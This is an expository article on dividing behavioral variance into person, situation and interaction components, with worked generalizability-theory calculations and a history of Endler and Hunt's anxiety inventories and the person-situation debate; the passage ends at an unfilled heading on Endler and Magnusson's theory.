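# Partitioning behavioral variance into person, situation and interaction components

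## How behavior is divided into person, situation and interaction

People differ from one another in how they behave, and each person also behaves differently from one situation to the next. Partitioning behavioral variance is a statistical method for estimating how much of that variation is associated with the person, how much with the situation, and how much with the particular pairing of the two. If a man is more nervous than his friends on average, that is a person effect. Most people are more nervous before a speech than at breakfast, which is a situation effect. Suppose this man is happy to speak in public but dreads first dates, while his sister enjoys dates and dreads public speaking. Neither his general nervousness nor the usual effects of speeches and dates explain this contrast. Psychologists call it an interaction between person and situation, and from the 1960s on several of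 them reported that it was larger than either of the other two components. In 2025 and 2026, researchers asked the same question about language models, replacing persons with models and situations with prompts.

The question became urgent in 1968, when the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. Personality researchers had largely assumed that people high in a trait such as conscientiousness would show it more than others across many kinds of situation. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts how evidence against this assumption had been accumulating for forty years. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb had kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, looking for introverts and extraverts, and found that behavior in one situation correlated with behavior in another at only about .14 on average. Mischel's 1968 book proposed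 the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that kept turning up between personality questionnaires and behavior measured in some other way (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to .40. Many readers concluded that situations matter more than traits. Defenders of traits answered that .40 is not small. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, equates it with 70% correct predictions where guessing would give 50%, and points out that famous experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, produced effects equivalent to correlations of .36 to .42.

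Comparing a correlation for traits with a correlation for situations leaves out the interaction between the two. Mischel came to think that both camps had missed the point by assuming that the more the person explained, the less the situation could. To measure the person, situation and interaction components at once, a researcher needs a crossed design, in which every person meets every situation. Ordinary life rarely provides one; nervous people, for example, avoid giving speeches. If one person gives only speeches and another attends only funerals, a difference between them may come from the people, the events, or one person's peculiar reaction to one event, and no calculation can separate these. Rating each person in a separate set of several situations helps a little, because it allows an estimate of how much people differ in general. However, *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*,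 teaching material from the National Council on Measurement in Education, explains that this design still merges the effect of the situations with the interaction.

### A worked table

Suppose three people rate their anxiety in the same three situations. The situations come from *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016), a review of the method, but the scores are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

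| | Speech | First date | Funeral | Person mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Situation mean | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The number in the bottom right corner, 10, is the grand mean, the average of all nine scores. Three definitions follow from the table.

- The **person effect** is how far one person's average over all the situations lies from the grand mean. It is +3 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C.
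- The **situation effect** is how far the average response to one situation, taken over everyone, lies from the grand mean. It is −3 for the speech, 0 for the date and +3 for the funeral.
- The **interaction** is what remains of a score after the grand mean, the person effect and the situation effect have gone, provided that it repeats on retesting.

For person *p* in situation *s*, the remainder is the score minus the person mean minus the situation mean plus the grand mean:

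$$X_{ps} - \bar{X}_p - \bar{X}_s + \bar{X}$$

The formula adds the grand mean back at the end because the person mean and the situation mean each contain it, so subtracting both removes it twice. For A giving a speech, the formula gives 14 − 13 − 7 + 10 = +4. The other eight cells work the same way.

| | Speech | First date | Funeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| B | −2 | +4 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −2 | +4 |

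Each person is unusually anxious in one situation. A and C both score 14 at the funeral, but for different reasons. A is an anxious person at an event that makes most people anxious, while C is a calm person who finds funerals especially upsetting. A row of this table is a person's profile, the pattern of highs and lows across situations after the general levels are removed.

Each component's sum of squares is the total of its squared effects over all nine cells. Each person effect appears in three cells, so persons contribute 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. The same calculation gives 54 for situations. The remainders contribute three 16s and six 4s, or 72. These add up to 180, which is also the sum of the scores' squared distances from the grand mean, so the three components account for all the variation. Dividing by 180 gives sum-of-squares shares of 30% for persons, 30% for situations and 40% for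 the remainder.

Many studies report a different set of percentages, which they reach in two more steps. The analyst first divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of values in it that are free to vary. Three person effects that must sum to zero have two degrees of freedom, three situation effects likewise have two, and the remainder has 2 × 2 = 4. The results are the mean squares, 27, 27 and 18. The second step estimates the variance components, meaning the variance of each kind of effect in the whole population from which the persons or the situations came. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the standard estimators. For persons it is

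$$\hat\sigma^2(p) = \frac{MS(p) - MS(ps)}{n_s} = \frac{27 - 18}{3} = 3$$

where $n_s$ is the number of situations. The situation component is also (27 − 18)/3 = 3, this time dividing by the number of persons. The component for the remainder is simply its mean square, 18.

| | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 54 | 30% | 2 | 27 | 3 | 12.5% |
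| Situation | 54 | 30% | 2 | 27 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Interaction and residual | 72 | 40% | 4 | 18 | 18 | 75% |

### Why the two sets of percentages differ

The same nine scores give person, situation and interaction shares of 30, 30 and 40% when calculated from sums of squares, and 12.5, 12.5 and 75% when calculated from variance components. Both sets are correct. The sum-of-squares shares describe these three people in these three situations, while the variance-component shares are estimates for people and situations in general.

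The gap between them comes from the person means. A's mean of 13 reflects A's general level of anxiety, but it also includes the average of A's peculiar reactions to a speech, a date and a funeral, which is not zero over only three situations. (The remainders in A's row do sum to zero, but only because the formula measures them from A's mean in these same three situations.) Differences between person means are therefore partly due to interaction. If the remainder has a variance of 18, it will by itself produce a person sum of squares of about 2 × 18 = 36, which leaves only 18 of the observed 54 for lasting differences between persons. Brennan's estimator subtracts this contribution, and does the same for the situation means.

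Sum-of-squares shares get closer to variance-component shares as a study includes more people and situations. With the same variance components of 3, 3 and 18, persons would account for about 19% of the total sum of squares and the remainder for about 63% in a study of ten people in ten situations. With a hundred of each, they would account for about 13% and 74%, close to the component shares of 12.5% and 75%. Small studies that report sum-of-squares shares therefore tend to make the person and the situation look more important, relative to the interaction, than studies of the same behavior that report variance components.

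Variance components are hard to estimate. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call this the Achilles heel of the approach. Their formula for the sampling variance of an estimated component squares each mean square that enters the estimate, divides it by its degrees of freedom, adds the results, doubles the sum, and divides by the square of the estimator's own divisor. For the person component in the worked table, that comes to 2 × (27²/2 + 18²/4)/9 = 99, so the estimate of 3 has a standard error of about 10. The table's nine scores illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to support conclusions about people in general. Adding people does not solve the whole problem. A study with 500 people and 12 situations still has only 11 degrees of freedom for situations, so its estimate of the situation component will be imprecise.

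The estimates can be negative. If the person means had been 12, 10 and 8, with the same remainders, the person mean square would have been 12 and the estimated component (12 − 18)/3 = −2, which is impossible for a variance. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but Shavelson and Webb relay a warning that this biases the estimates.

### What the 18 contains

Each person in the table has one score in each situation. A's +4 before the speech might equally reflect a lasting fear of speaking, a bad night's sleep, or a careless mark on the rating scale. With only one score per cell, nobody can tell these apart, so the interaction is confounded with the residual, the variation that no term in the design explains. Shavelson and Webb add an *e*, for error, to the component's subscript as a reminder.

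Only repeated measurements can separate the interaction from the residual. Suppose A, B and C go through all three situations several more times, and repeated scores in the same cell have a variance of 12. Then 12 of the 18 is residual and 6 is interaction, and the interaction's share of the total falls from 75% to 25%. If the repeated scores had a variance of 16, only 2 would remain for the interaction, less than the person component of 3. A study with one score per cell may therefore be unable to show whether the interaction is larger than the person component.

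The repeats also need to fall on different days. When a study includes only one condition of some kind, such as one occasion or one rater, researchers can't separate that condition's influence from the other effects, which NCME's material calls the "problem of one." If A had bad news on the morning of the study, all of A's scores go up together, and the analysis attributes the rise to A's personality. This is one reason reliability figures from a single sitting are nearly always higher than figures from testing the same people twice.

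### Generalizability theory

The statistical methods for dividing behavior this way came from educational testing. Classical test theory treats a test score as the sum of a true score and a single error term. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues found this too crude, because the questions, the examiner or the day can each distort an exam mark, and these problems have different remedies. Around 1960 they began to develop generalizability theory, which deals with how well scores from the sampled conditions represent scores over a wider set of conditions. They set it out in full in a 1972 book.

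In this theory, a facet is a set of similar conditions of measurement, such as all the essay questions an examiner might set, or all the situations in which someone might be anxious. The universe of generalization is the set of conditions to which the user of a score intends it to apply. The theory replaces the true score with a universe score, which Cronbach's group described, in a passage Shavelson and Webb quote, as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations".

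An investigator has to decide which observations count as acceptable. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan describes a hypothetical investigator, Smith, who measures writing ability and accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters. Another investigator might want high-school teachers. Smith's choice isn't wrong, but it may make the results useless to the other investigator, and neither can tell from the scores alone which universe of raters is right.

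A facet is random when the conditions in the study represent a larger set, and others from that set would have worked equally well. It is fixed when the investigator is interested only in those conditions. For now, we treat the three situations in the worked table as random, a sample from the many situations that can make people anxious.

How good a person's average score is depends on what one wants it for. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in the queue at a motor-vehicle office, to take the example in W. W. Norton's chapter, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue too. If the aim is only to rank people who all meet the same situations, a situation that raises or lowers everyone together does no harm. The generalizability coefficient is the reliability of such comparisons, and its only source of error is the interaction together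 with the residual:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(ps)/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of situations over which one averages. If the aim is to state a person's actual level, then an unusually frightening batch of situations does matter, because it pushes the person's average up. The dependability index, which measures the reliability of a score's absolute level, therefore counts the situation effect as error too:

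$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(s)/n + \sigma^2(ps)/n}$$

The numbers from the worked table, 3, 3 and 18, give these values:

| Situations averaged | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With three situations, the generalizability coefficient is 3/(3 + 6), or 0.33. With twelve, the error shrinks to 18/12 = 1.5 and the coefficient rises to 3/4.5, or 0.67. The dependability index at twelve situations adds 3/12 = 0.25 to the denominator, so it is 3/4.75, or 0.63. The two values are close because the situation component is small. They would differ more if some situations frightened everyone and others frightened nobody.

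Raising the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.90 takes thirty more situations, while raising it from 0.33 to 0.67 took only nine. In Brennan's example, going from .50 to .55 takes 22% more test items, and going from .90 to .95 takes 111% more. Brennan also advises against reporting the coefficients without the error variances behind them, and the worked table shows why. At three situations, the error variance for a person's absolute level is 1 + 6 = 7, so A's mean of 13 will typically miss A's universe score by about 2.6 points. That is nearly the distance between A and B, which most readers would not gather from a coefficient of 0.30 alone.

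The 0.14 in the first row of the table bears on the dispute of 1968. Given these variance components, it is also the correlation one would expect between people's scores in one situation and another, and it happens to match the average that Newcomb found among the boys at the camp. Newcomb took the figure as a failure and left the study of personality for social psychology. But if the average correlation between single situations is 0.14, an average over all 21 situations has a reliability of about 0.77, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of a lengthened test (algebraically the same as the generalizability coefficient). So a boy's average over the whole summer could be a decent guide to how he differed from other boys, even if his behavior at meals told little about his behavior on a hike.

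This was essentially the reply that defenders of traits made in the late 1970s, when they urged their colleagues to average over many occasions. The reply is sound but narrower than it may appear, because averaging does not reduce the interaction itself. After twelve situations, or fifty-four, we know A's general level of anxiety quite well but still cannot predict with much confidence how anxious A will be on the next first date. Under the worked table's components, a person's score in a randomly chosen situation varies around that person's own average with a standard deviation of about 4.6, while people's averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of only 1.7. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* draws the same distinction, concluding that the situationists are right about momentary behavior and the defenders of traits are right about long-run trends.

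### Fixing the situations

The calculations in the last table treat the situations as a random sample. If an investigator treats them as fixed instead, the coefficients change, though the scores stay the same.

Brennan illustrates this with Smith's writing test, in which each person answers three essay questions and two raters mark every answer. The variance components are .25 for persons, .06 for questions, .02 for raters, .15 for the person-by-question interaction, .04 for person-by-rater, zero for question-by-rater, and .12 for the residual. If Smith wants to draw conclusions about writing in general, so that both questions and raters are random facets, the generalizability coefficient is .74 and the dependability index is .68. If Smith cares only about these three questions, the coefficients rise to .88 and .86. Part of the rise comes from the person-by-question interaction, which contributes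 .05 when averaged over the three questions. This variance moves from the error in the denominator to the universe score, because Smith now wants to measure only how well people answer these particular questions.

Treating the speech, the date and the funeral in the worked table as a fixed set raises the generalizability coefficient considerably, but the investigator can then generalize only to those three situations. If the residual variance of 18 contains no noise, the variance of universe scores is 3 + 18/3 = 9, which equals the variance of the three person means, 13, 10 and 7. This leaves no error, so the coefficient is 1, compared with 0.33 when situations are random. If 12 of the 18 is noise, as supposed earlier, the fixed-set coefficient is 5/9, or 0.56.

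As descriptions of a person's traits become narrower, they become safer but explain less. Funder describes how the retreat from broad traits can go. Mary is dominant at work but not at home, and then it turns out that at home she gives way over dinner but not over money, so the description splits again. Saying that someone has a tendency to dominate business meetings adds almost nothing to the observation that she dominates them. A broad trait, by contrast, makes predictions about situations nobody has yet looked at, and these can turn out false.

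### The same interaction as error and as subject

If the speech, the date and the funeral in the worked table were three items on a questionnaire instead, the arithmetic would be the same. The remainder would then be how much the differences between people depend on the item, which a tester who wants a single score per person calls measurement error. Cronbach's alpha, the reliability figure psychologists most often quote for questionnaires, is the generalizability coefficient of such a table.

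This use also appears in medical research. *A Longitudinal Study on Development and Validation of the Prostate Cancer Scale* describes a quality-of-life questionnaire for men with prostate cancer that was tested on 115 patients, who all answered the same items. In the physical section, the estimated variance components were 0.172 for persons, 0.209 for items and 1.017 for their interaction. These are about 12, 15 and 73% of the total, close to the proportions in the worked table. The paper identifies the interaction as the main source of measurement error. That description fits because the section is meant to measure how well a patient is physically, and a different set of sensible questions would have done so equally well.

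Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt, who were at the University of Illinois with Cronbach in the early 1960s, saw that the calculation would also work for situations, and applied it to anxiety. They wanted to study the variation that a tester averages away. According to Mischel, once everyone had accepted that behavior varies a great deal from situation to situation, psychologists still had to argue about whether to treat that variation as noise around a person's true level and average it out, or to look for a stable pattern in it. He gives the example of two people with the same average level of aggression. One bullies those beneath him and is unusually friendly to those with power over him, and the other does the reverse. Their person effects are identical, because averaging over situations removes a difference that anyone working for them would notice.

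The example depends on the pattern recurring when the person is observed again, and Funder doubts that such patterns are easy to find. A profile across situations is a residual, what is left after general levels are subtracted, and some of it is sure to be error. The subtraction removes the steadiest part of behavior but leaves the noise, so profiles should repeat less well than averages do, even if they are real. Funder cites a 2008 analysis by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff that compared the two in the same people. The stability of general levels was around .80, while that of the profiles was about .30, a figure Funder notes was already familiar from Mischel's 1968 book.

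## Endler and Hunt's anxiety questionnaires

In the 1950s and 1960s psychologists often measured anxiety with the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire that gives each person a single score for anxiety in general. Studies that used it kept contradicting one another. Endler, Hunt and their colleague A. J. Rosenstein thought they knew why. The scale picked up differences between people, but it missed the situation a person is in and the form that the person's anxiety takes. In 1962 they published a questionnaire meant to cover all three, the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness. (The letters stand for situation and response.)

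*A Factor Analytic Study of Anxiety Inducing Situations* (Gillette, 1972) describes Endler and Hunt's inventory, which listed 11 situations, each with the same 14 reactions. Students imagined being in each situation and rated the strength of each reaction from 1 to 5, for a total of 154 ratings. Situations in this and later versions included starting on a long car trip, getting up to speak before a large group, and receiving a summons from the police. The reactions ranged from distress and avoidance, through bodily signs of arousal, to exhilaration and enjoyment. The first respondents were introductory psychology students at the University of Illinois and Pennsylvania State University.

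Endler and his colleagues chose the situations by intuition. They wanted ones that most first- and second-year students would know, some social and some not, some harmless and some threatening. They admitted that there was "no strong defense at this point" for this choice.

### Reactions as a third facet

The S-R Inventory goes some way toward separating the interaction from the residual, because each student gives 14 scores per situation. Suppose a student dreads speeches. If a racing heart, a dry mouth and the wish to leave all get higher ratings than one would expect from this student's general level and from the usual effect of speeches, the excess counts as person-by-situation interaction. If only the dry mouth stands out, it counts mostly as part of the remainder. The estimate of the interaction comes from comparing the two kinds of variation:

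$$\hat\sigma^2(ps) = \frac{MS(ps) - MS(psr,e)}{n_r}$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of reactions, 14, and *psr,e* stands for whatever is left at the level of single ratings.

The third facet, which Endler and Hunt called mode of response, adds three interaction terms, which Krahé (1990) lists in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*. The first is between person and mode, as when some people sweat more than others relative to their other reactions, whatever the situation. The second is between situation and mode, as when a situation makes nearly everyone's heart race without making them want to leave. The third is a three-way interaction, where a particular person has a particular reaction in a particular situation.

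A single sitting can't separate this three-way interaction from error, because each student rates each reaction in each situation only once. It can show that a person-by-situation interaction repeats across reactions, but not that it lasts. A student who got a speeding ticket that morning may give high ratings to all fourteen reactions to a police summons, and the analysis will count this as person-by-situation interaction even if the fright is gone in a week.

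In 1968, Endler and Hunt gave versions of the inventory twice to nine samples to estimate the three-way interaction, which they expected to account for about 10% of the total variance. According to Gillette, it accounted for between 0 and 11%, while error accounted for between 10 and 47%. Endler and Hunt attributed the large error to the boredom and irritation of people who had to fill in the questionnaire again. That is plausible for a questionnaire of this kind, though people who were bored the second time may not have been very attentive the first time either.

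### From situations to interactions

The first analysis, in 1962, suggested that situations matter far more than persons and that the interaction between them hardly matters, which is almost the opposite of the result for which the inventory is now known. The ratio of situations to persons was almost 4 to 1 in the Illinois sample and more than 12 to 1 at Penn State. All the interactions together contributed 3.5% in one sample and 2.36% in the other.

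Endler and his colleagues had mistakenly compared mean squares instead of variance components. Each mean square includes its variance component multiplied by the number of ratings in each average. A student's average is based on 11 × 14 = 154 ratings. With 100 students, a situation's average would be based on 100 × 14 = 1,400. So even if the person and situation components were equal, the situation mean square would be much larger, and the gap would widen as more students were added.

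In 1966 Endler and Hunt corrected this by reanalyzing the old data with estimated variance components. They also added a sample of students from a Canadian university. The ratio of situation variance to person variance fell to roughly 1 to 1. Mode of response had the largest main effect, four or five times that of situations and two to five times that of persons. Nearly a third of the variance now came from the two-way interactions.

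Gillette gives the interactions as percentages but the main effects only as ratios. If persons account for 5%, the figure that Cartwright (1975), in *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness*, gave for the inventory, the other values follow approximately:

| Source of variance | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Person | 5% |
| Situation | 5% |
| Mode of response | 22% |
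| Person × situation | 10% |
| Person × mode | 11% |
| Situation × mode | 8% |
| Three-way interaction and error | 39% |

The first three rows and the last are a reconstruction and could easily be off by a few points, but they fit the published ratios. They show how much of the total variance comes from neither persons nor situations as such. The interaction between person and situation is about twice as large as either one alone, but only a tenth of the total.

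Endler and Hunt then tested whether the result depended on their choice of items and students. For a study published in 1969, they made six forms of the inventory, with situations drawn at random from a list of 200. They gave these to 22 samples of males and 21 of females, ranging from junior-high pupils to adults and drawn from different social classes. The proportions were generally similar to those found before, and the two-way interactions still accounted for more variance than persons and situations combined. But situations accounted for 7.78% of the variance among females and only 3.9% among males. The share for mode of response was larger among older people and smaller in the higher social classes, where the person and situation shares were larger.

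*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* summarizes this work with averages over 22 samples, attributing 8% of the variance to persons, 7% to situations and 17% to their interaction. The review does not include an explanation of the remaining 68%.

All three percentages are larger than the 1966 figures would suggest, most likely because they use a different denominator. Dropping everything that involves mode of response from the table above removes 22 + 11 + 8 = 41 points, so the total falls from 100 to 59. The person share then rises from 5% to 8%, and the interaction share rises from 10% to 17%. The 22 samples are probably the male ones, since the men's situation share of 3.9% becomes about 7% on the same calculation. If the averages do leave out mode of response, nearly all of the missing 68% is three-way interaction and error, which make up 39/59, or 66%, of the reduced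 total. If they are instead shares of the full variance, the missing part also includes mode of response and its interactions with persons and with situations.

### Cartwright's paradox

Cartwright pointed out that the S-R Inventory has a reliability of .95, which is excellent for a psychological test, even though only 5% of its variance is due to persons. It seems contradictory that a test could measure differences between people so well when those differences account for so little of its variance.

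The answer is that the 5% describes single ratings, while the .95 describes a total over all 154 of them. In the table, the variance that can disturb a comparison between two students is 10 + 11 + 39 = 60. The situation effect, the mode effect and the interaction between them drop out, since they are the same for both students. If we treat the 154 ratings as interchangeable items, the generalizability coefficient is

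$$E\rho^2 = \frac{5}{5 + 60/154} = \frac{5}{5.39} = 0.93$$

This is close to .95, considering how rough the inputs are.

However, the ratings are not really interchangeable. They come from only 11 situations and 14 reactions, so averaging reduces the person-by-situation interaction by a factor of 11, not 154. If the aim is to learn how anxious people are in general, with other situations and other reactions, the formula becomes

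$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p) + \frac{\sigma^2(ps)}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2(pr)}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2(psr,e)}{n_s n_r}} = \frac{5}{5 + 0.91 + 0.79 + 0.25} = 0.72$$

Treating the 11 situations and 14 reactions as fixed gives a coefficient of 0.96, so the reported reliability is believable for anxiety measured with these particular situations and reactions. It is probably too high as a measure of how well the inventory ranks people by their anxiety in general.

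Cartwright also objected to the 5% figure. The inventory is both a test and an experimental design, and the total variance of the design includes variation that has nothing to do with how people differ. Suppose Endler and Hunt had changed an item about the heart beating faster to one about the heart beating slightly faster, and everyone had marked it two points higher. The students would differ from one another exactly as before, but the variance due to mode of response would probably change, and with it the percentage due to persons. Cartwright concluded that variance from situations and modes of response should not be part of the total used to judge individual differences, and that the inventory's results do not have the drastic implications for other anxiety questionnaires that people had claimed.

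This seems right for mode of response, since the size of its effect depends heavily on wording, but it is less clearly right for situations. Someone comparing students with one another can ignore the fact that speeches frighten nearly everyone, but Endler and Hunt wanted to know what anxiety varies with, and the effect of speeches is part of the answer.

Changing the denominator does not change the ranking. With the situation effect, the mode effect and their interaction removed, the total in the table is 65, so persons account for 8% and the person-by-situation interaction for 15%. The interaction is still twice as large. Cartwright's argument shows that 5% is a poor measure of how much personality matters, but it gives no reason to think the person component is larger than the interaction.

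Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi (1981), in *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness to measure sources*, objected that the inventory does not clearly distinguish the person from the mode of response. This could affect the ranking. If Richard sweats in every situation and Stephen gets a knot in his stomach in every situation, most people would call that a lasting difference between them, but the analysis counts it as part of the person-by-mode interaction. In the table this interaction is 11%. Adding it to the 5% for persons gives 16% for individual differences that hold across situations, against 10% for those that depend on the situation. Whether to add them depends on what one means by a trait. The sum is hard to justify if the trait is "anxious", since sweating and stomach trouble are different things, but it is natural if the trait is "has a characteristic way of being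 anxious".

### Hostility and the five-factor traits

Anxiety could be a special case. People fear different things, and other characteristics could plausibly be less tied to particular situations.

In 1968, Endler and Hunt published hostility inventories in the same format and compared the proportions of variance with those for anxiety. Violato (1988), in *Interactionism in Psychology and Education*, concludes that across the hostility and anxiety studies, the interaction component is typically larger than either the person or the situation component. Violato is a critic of the approach, so he had no motive to favor it, but because he treats the two sets of studies together, his conclusion doesn't show how closely the results for hostility resemble those for anxiety.

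Guus Van Heck and colleagues (1994) studied broader traits. They asked Dutch and Italian college students to describe themselves in a wide range of situations, using the traits of the widely used five-factor model of personality (neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness). One student might be agreeable in a quarrel and disagreeable when playing a game, while another might show the reverse. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reports that persons, situations and their interaction each accounted for about 12% of the variance.

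In a 1996 study, Hendriks again worked with Dutch students and added peer reports. Persons accounted for about 20% of the variance, situations for about 12% and the interaction for about 20%.

| Study | Person | Situation | Interaction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endler and Hunt, anxiety, 22 samples | 8% | 7% | 17% | 68% |
| Van Heck and colleagues, five-factor traits | 12% | 12% | 12% | 64% |
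| Hendriks, five-factor traits | 20% | 12% | 20% | 48% |

The review fairly counts all three studies as evidence of strong interactions, since 12% and 20% are not small compared with the other components. But the interaction was twice as large as the person component for anxiety, and only equal to it for the five-factor traits. A psychologist who had started with agreeableness instead of fear of speeches might never have concluded that the interaction was the main thing to study. The comparison is loose, because the studies used different items and situations, and "everything else" is the largest entry in every row.

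### Chosen situations and imagined reactions

Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi also objected that Endler and Hunt had not selected the situations and modes of response at random. It is hard to say what population of situations a hand-picked list represents. In a 1983 critique that Krahé relays, Adrian Furnham and Jos Jaspars argued that researchers can largely determine the size of a component in advance by choosing persons, situations or reactions that are very similar or very different. If every situation chosen is about equally frightening, the situation component will be small, however much situations in general differ.

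In their 1969 study, Endler and Hunt added less threatening situations to find the limits of the situation share. Among men, the share rose from a maximum of 5.1% in the 1962 data to a median of 10.71%, and among women from a maximum of 9.7% to a median of 13.1%. The highest values in any sample were 13.7% for men and 19.9% for women. So a figure such as "7% for situations" depends partly on which situations the questionnaire includes.

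Drawing situations at random from a list of 200 partly answered the objection. But Endler, Hunt and their colleagues had written the list themselves, so their choices still determined which situations could be drawn.

Gillette tried to avoid the problem by starting with situations derived empirically rather than invented by researchers. He had 89 students rate how much anxiety each of 35 such situations caused, then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that rise and fall together. Endler and his colleagues had found three groups among their 11 situations: threats to a person's standing or goals, physical dangers, and a third whose meaning was unclear. Gillette found five, including dealings with other people, possible failure at a task, and (less clearly) physical danger. The overlap suggests that the original list was at least roughly representative of what worries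 students. But Gillette did not divide up the variance, so his results can't be used to work out how large any component should be.

Another limitation is that the students only imagined situations such as giving a speech or opening a police summons, and reported how they would react. Endler and Hunt therefore partitioned the variance in people's beliefs about their own anxiety. Such beliefs may be accurate, but there was already some evidence in 1962 that they differ from bodily anxiety. The 1962 test battery included an index of palm sweat, and in the Illinois sample a factor analysis of all the instruments separated self-reported anxiety from physiological anxiety.

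It is hard to know which component this inflates. A student who marks high numbers on every scale will look anxious, and this response bias inflates the person effect. Shared ideas about what is frightening could inflate the situation effect. A student who thinks of himself as hating speeches but not minding the police may report a sharper contrast than anyone would observe, which inflates the interaction. Hendriks's peer reports help a little, because a friend's description doesn't depend on the student's picture of himself, but it is still an impression of behavior, not a record of it.

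### What the interaction consists of

Even if 10 or 17% of the variance in anxiety ratings is interaction between person and situation, we still don't know which people are anxious in which situations, or why. Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi thought that Endler and Hunt deserved credit for trying to measure the interaction, but that dividing up variance could not clarify its nature. They recommended that researchers specify characteristics of persons and situations and include both in a study's design.

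Endler largely agreed. In a 1977 passage quoted by Violato, he admitted that such studies "do not tell us why" the interaction accounts for the variance it does. According to Krahé, Endler repeated in 1983 that S-R inventories show only the relative contributions of persons, situations and their interactions, and reveal nothing about the psychological processes behind them.

Charles Spielberger and his colleagues had already found that people with high scores on general anxiety scales react more strongly than others when they might fail or lose self-esteem, but not when they face physical danger. This interaction specifies which people will be unusually anxious and in which situations, so a new study could contradict it. Gillette's results partly did. He expected scores on Spielberger's trait scale to be related to anxiety about failure but not to anxiety about physical danger, and found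 that they were related to both.

Endler responded by developing a new questionnaire with Marilyn Okada in the mid-1970s, the S-R Inventory of General Trait Anxiousness. It replaced the list of particular events with broad classes of situation, including physical danger and daily routines. Each person gets a separate anxiety score for each class, so a researcher can predict that someone with a high score for physical danger will be unusually nervous on a cliff path.

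*Some attributes of an S-R inventory* (1981), a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, tested the new inventory and largely reproduced the original results. Physical danger aroused the most anxiety and daily routines the least, the scores for each class of situation were highly reliable, and the person-by-situation interaction was again an important source of variance. The thesis also found that the inventory maximizes the variance due to situations, as one would expect when they range from mortal danger to an ordinary day. The inventory is therefore better suited to describing how one person's anxiety differs from another's than to estimating how much situations matter in general.

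## The surveys of the 1970s and Endler and Magnusson's interactionism

In 1973 Kenneth Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, published *Situationism in Psychology*, an attack on the idea that behavior depends mainly on the situation. As part of his case, he surveyed eleven studies that had divided up behavioral variance, including Endler and Hunt's work with anxiety questionnaires. On average, persons accounted for about 13% of the variance, situations for about 10% and their interaction for about 21%. Several studies supplied more than one set of figures, and the interaction was larger than either the person or the situation effect in 14 of the 18 resulting comparisons.

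Violato lists later studies of dreaming, academic achievement and conformity that gave the same ranking. Much of this kind of evidence came from people's reports of how they would react in imagined situations. Some researchers observed actual behavior, but it was sometimes of little interest. Rudolf Moos, for example, counted how often people nodded, scratched themselves, moved their legs or smoked, and Violato doubts that anyone could build a general theory of personality on such behavior.

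Two years after Bowers's survey, Irwin Sarason, Ronald Smith and Edward Diener published a much larger one, of 102 studies, and reached a different conclusion. According to Krahé, they found that persons and situations each explained a similarly small percentage of the variance, and interactions explained even less.

The interaction was therefore the largest component in one survey and the smallest in the other, probably mainly because the surveys covered different kinds of study. In the designs that Bowers favored, each person is a separate row of the table, so the interaction includes every person's peculiar reactions to the situations studied. In a typical personality experiment, the researcher measures one characteristic, such as general anxiety, divides people into high and low scorers, and exposes them to two or three conditions. The interaction then includes only the part of people's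 peculiar reactions that is related to their anxiety scores. Suppose thirty people each dread a different event, and what they dread is unrelated to their general anxiety. The first design would show a large interaction and the second almost none.

Bowers's average for the interaction is also likely to be too high. According to Krahé, Furnham and Jaspars objected that studies with only persons and situations as factors typically confounded the interaction with error, and that observational studies rarely allowed for differences between observers. If 8 of the 21 percentage points Bowers attributed to the interaction were error, the interaction would be no larger than the person component.

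### Bowers's case against situationism

Bowers also argued that the experimental method gave situations an unfair advantage. Experimenters assign people to conditions at random so that personal differences cancel out, and then look for changes in behavior between conditions. If behavior stays the same, they usually blame a weak manipulation and try another. In *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, Schneider (1982) summarizes the point by saying that experimenters adjust the conditions until they get an effect and then conclude that situations control behavior.

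Bowers added that showing that a situation reliably affects behavior does not explain the effect. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, retells Bowers's example that letting go of an apple makes it fall, but explaining the fall requires gravity. Similarly, a psychologist who shows that an audience makes people nervous still has to say why, and the reason may lie in how people see audiences.

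Bowers drew his main positive claim from this, that situations are "as much a function of the person" as behavior is a function of the situation. People notice and interpret different things, so two guests at the same party may be in different situations. People also choose and influence their situations. Someone who likes company goes to more parties, and a rude guest will meet more hostility than the other guests do.

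### Endler and Magnusson's theory

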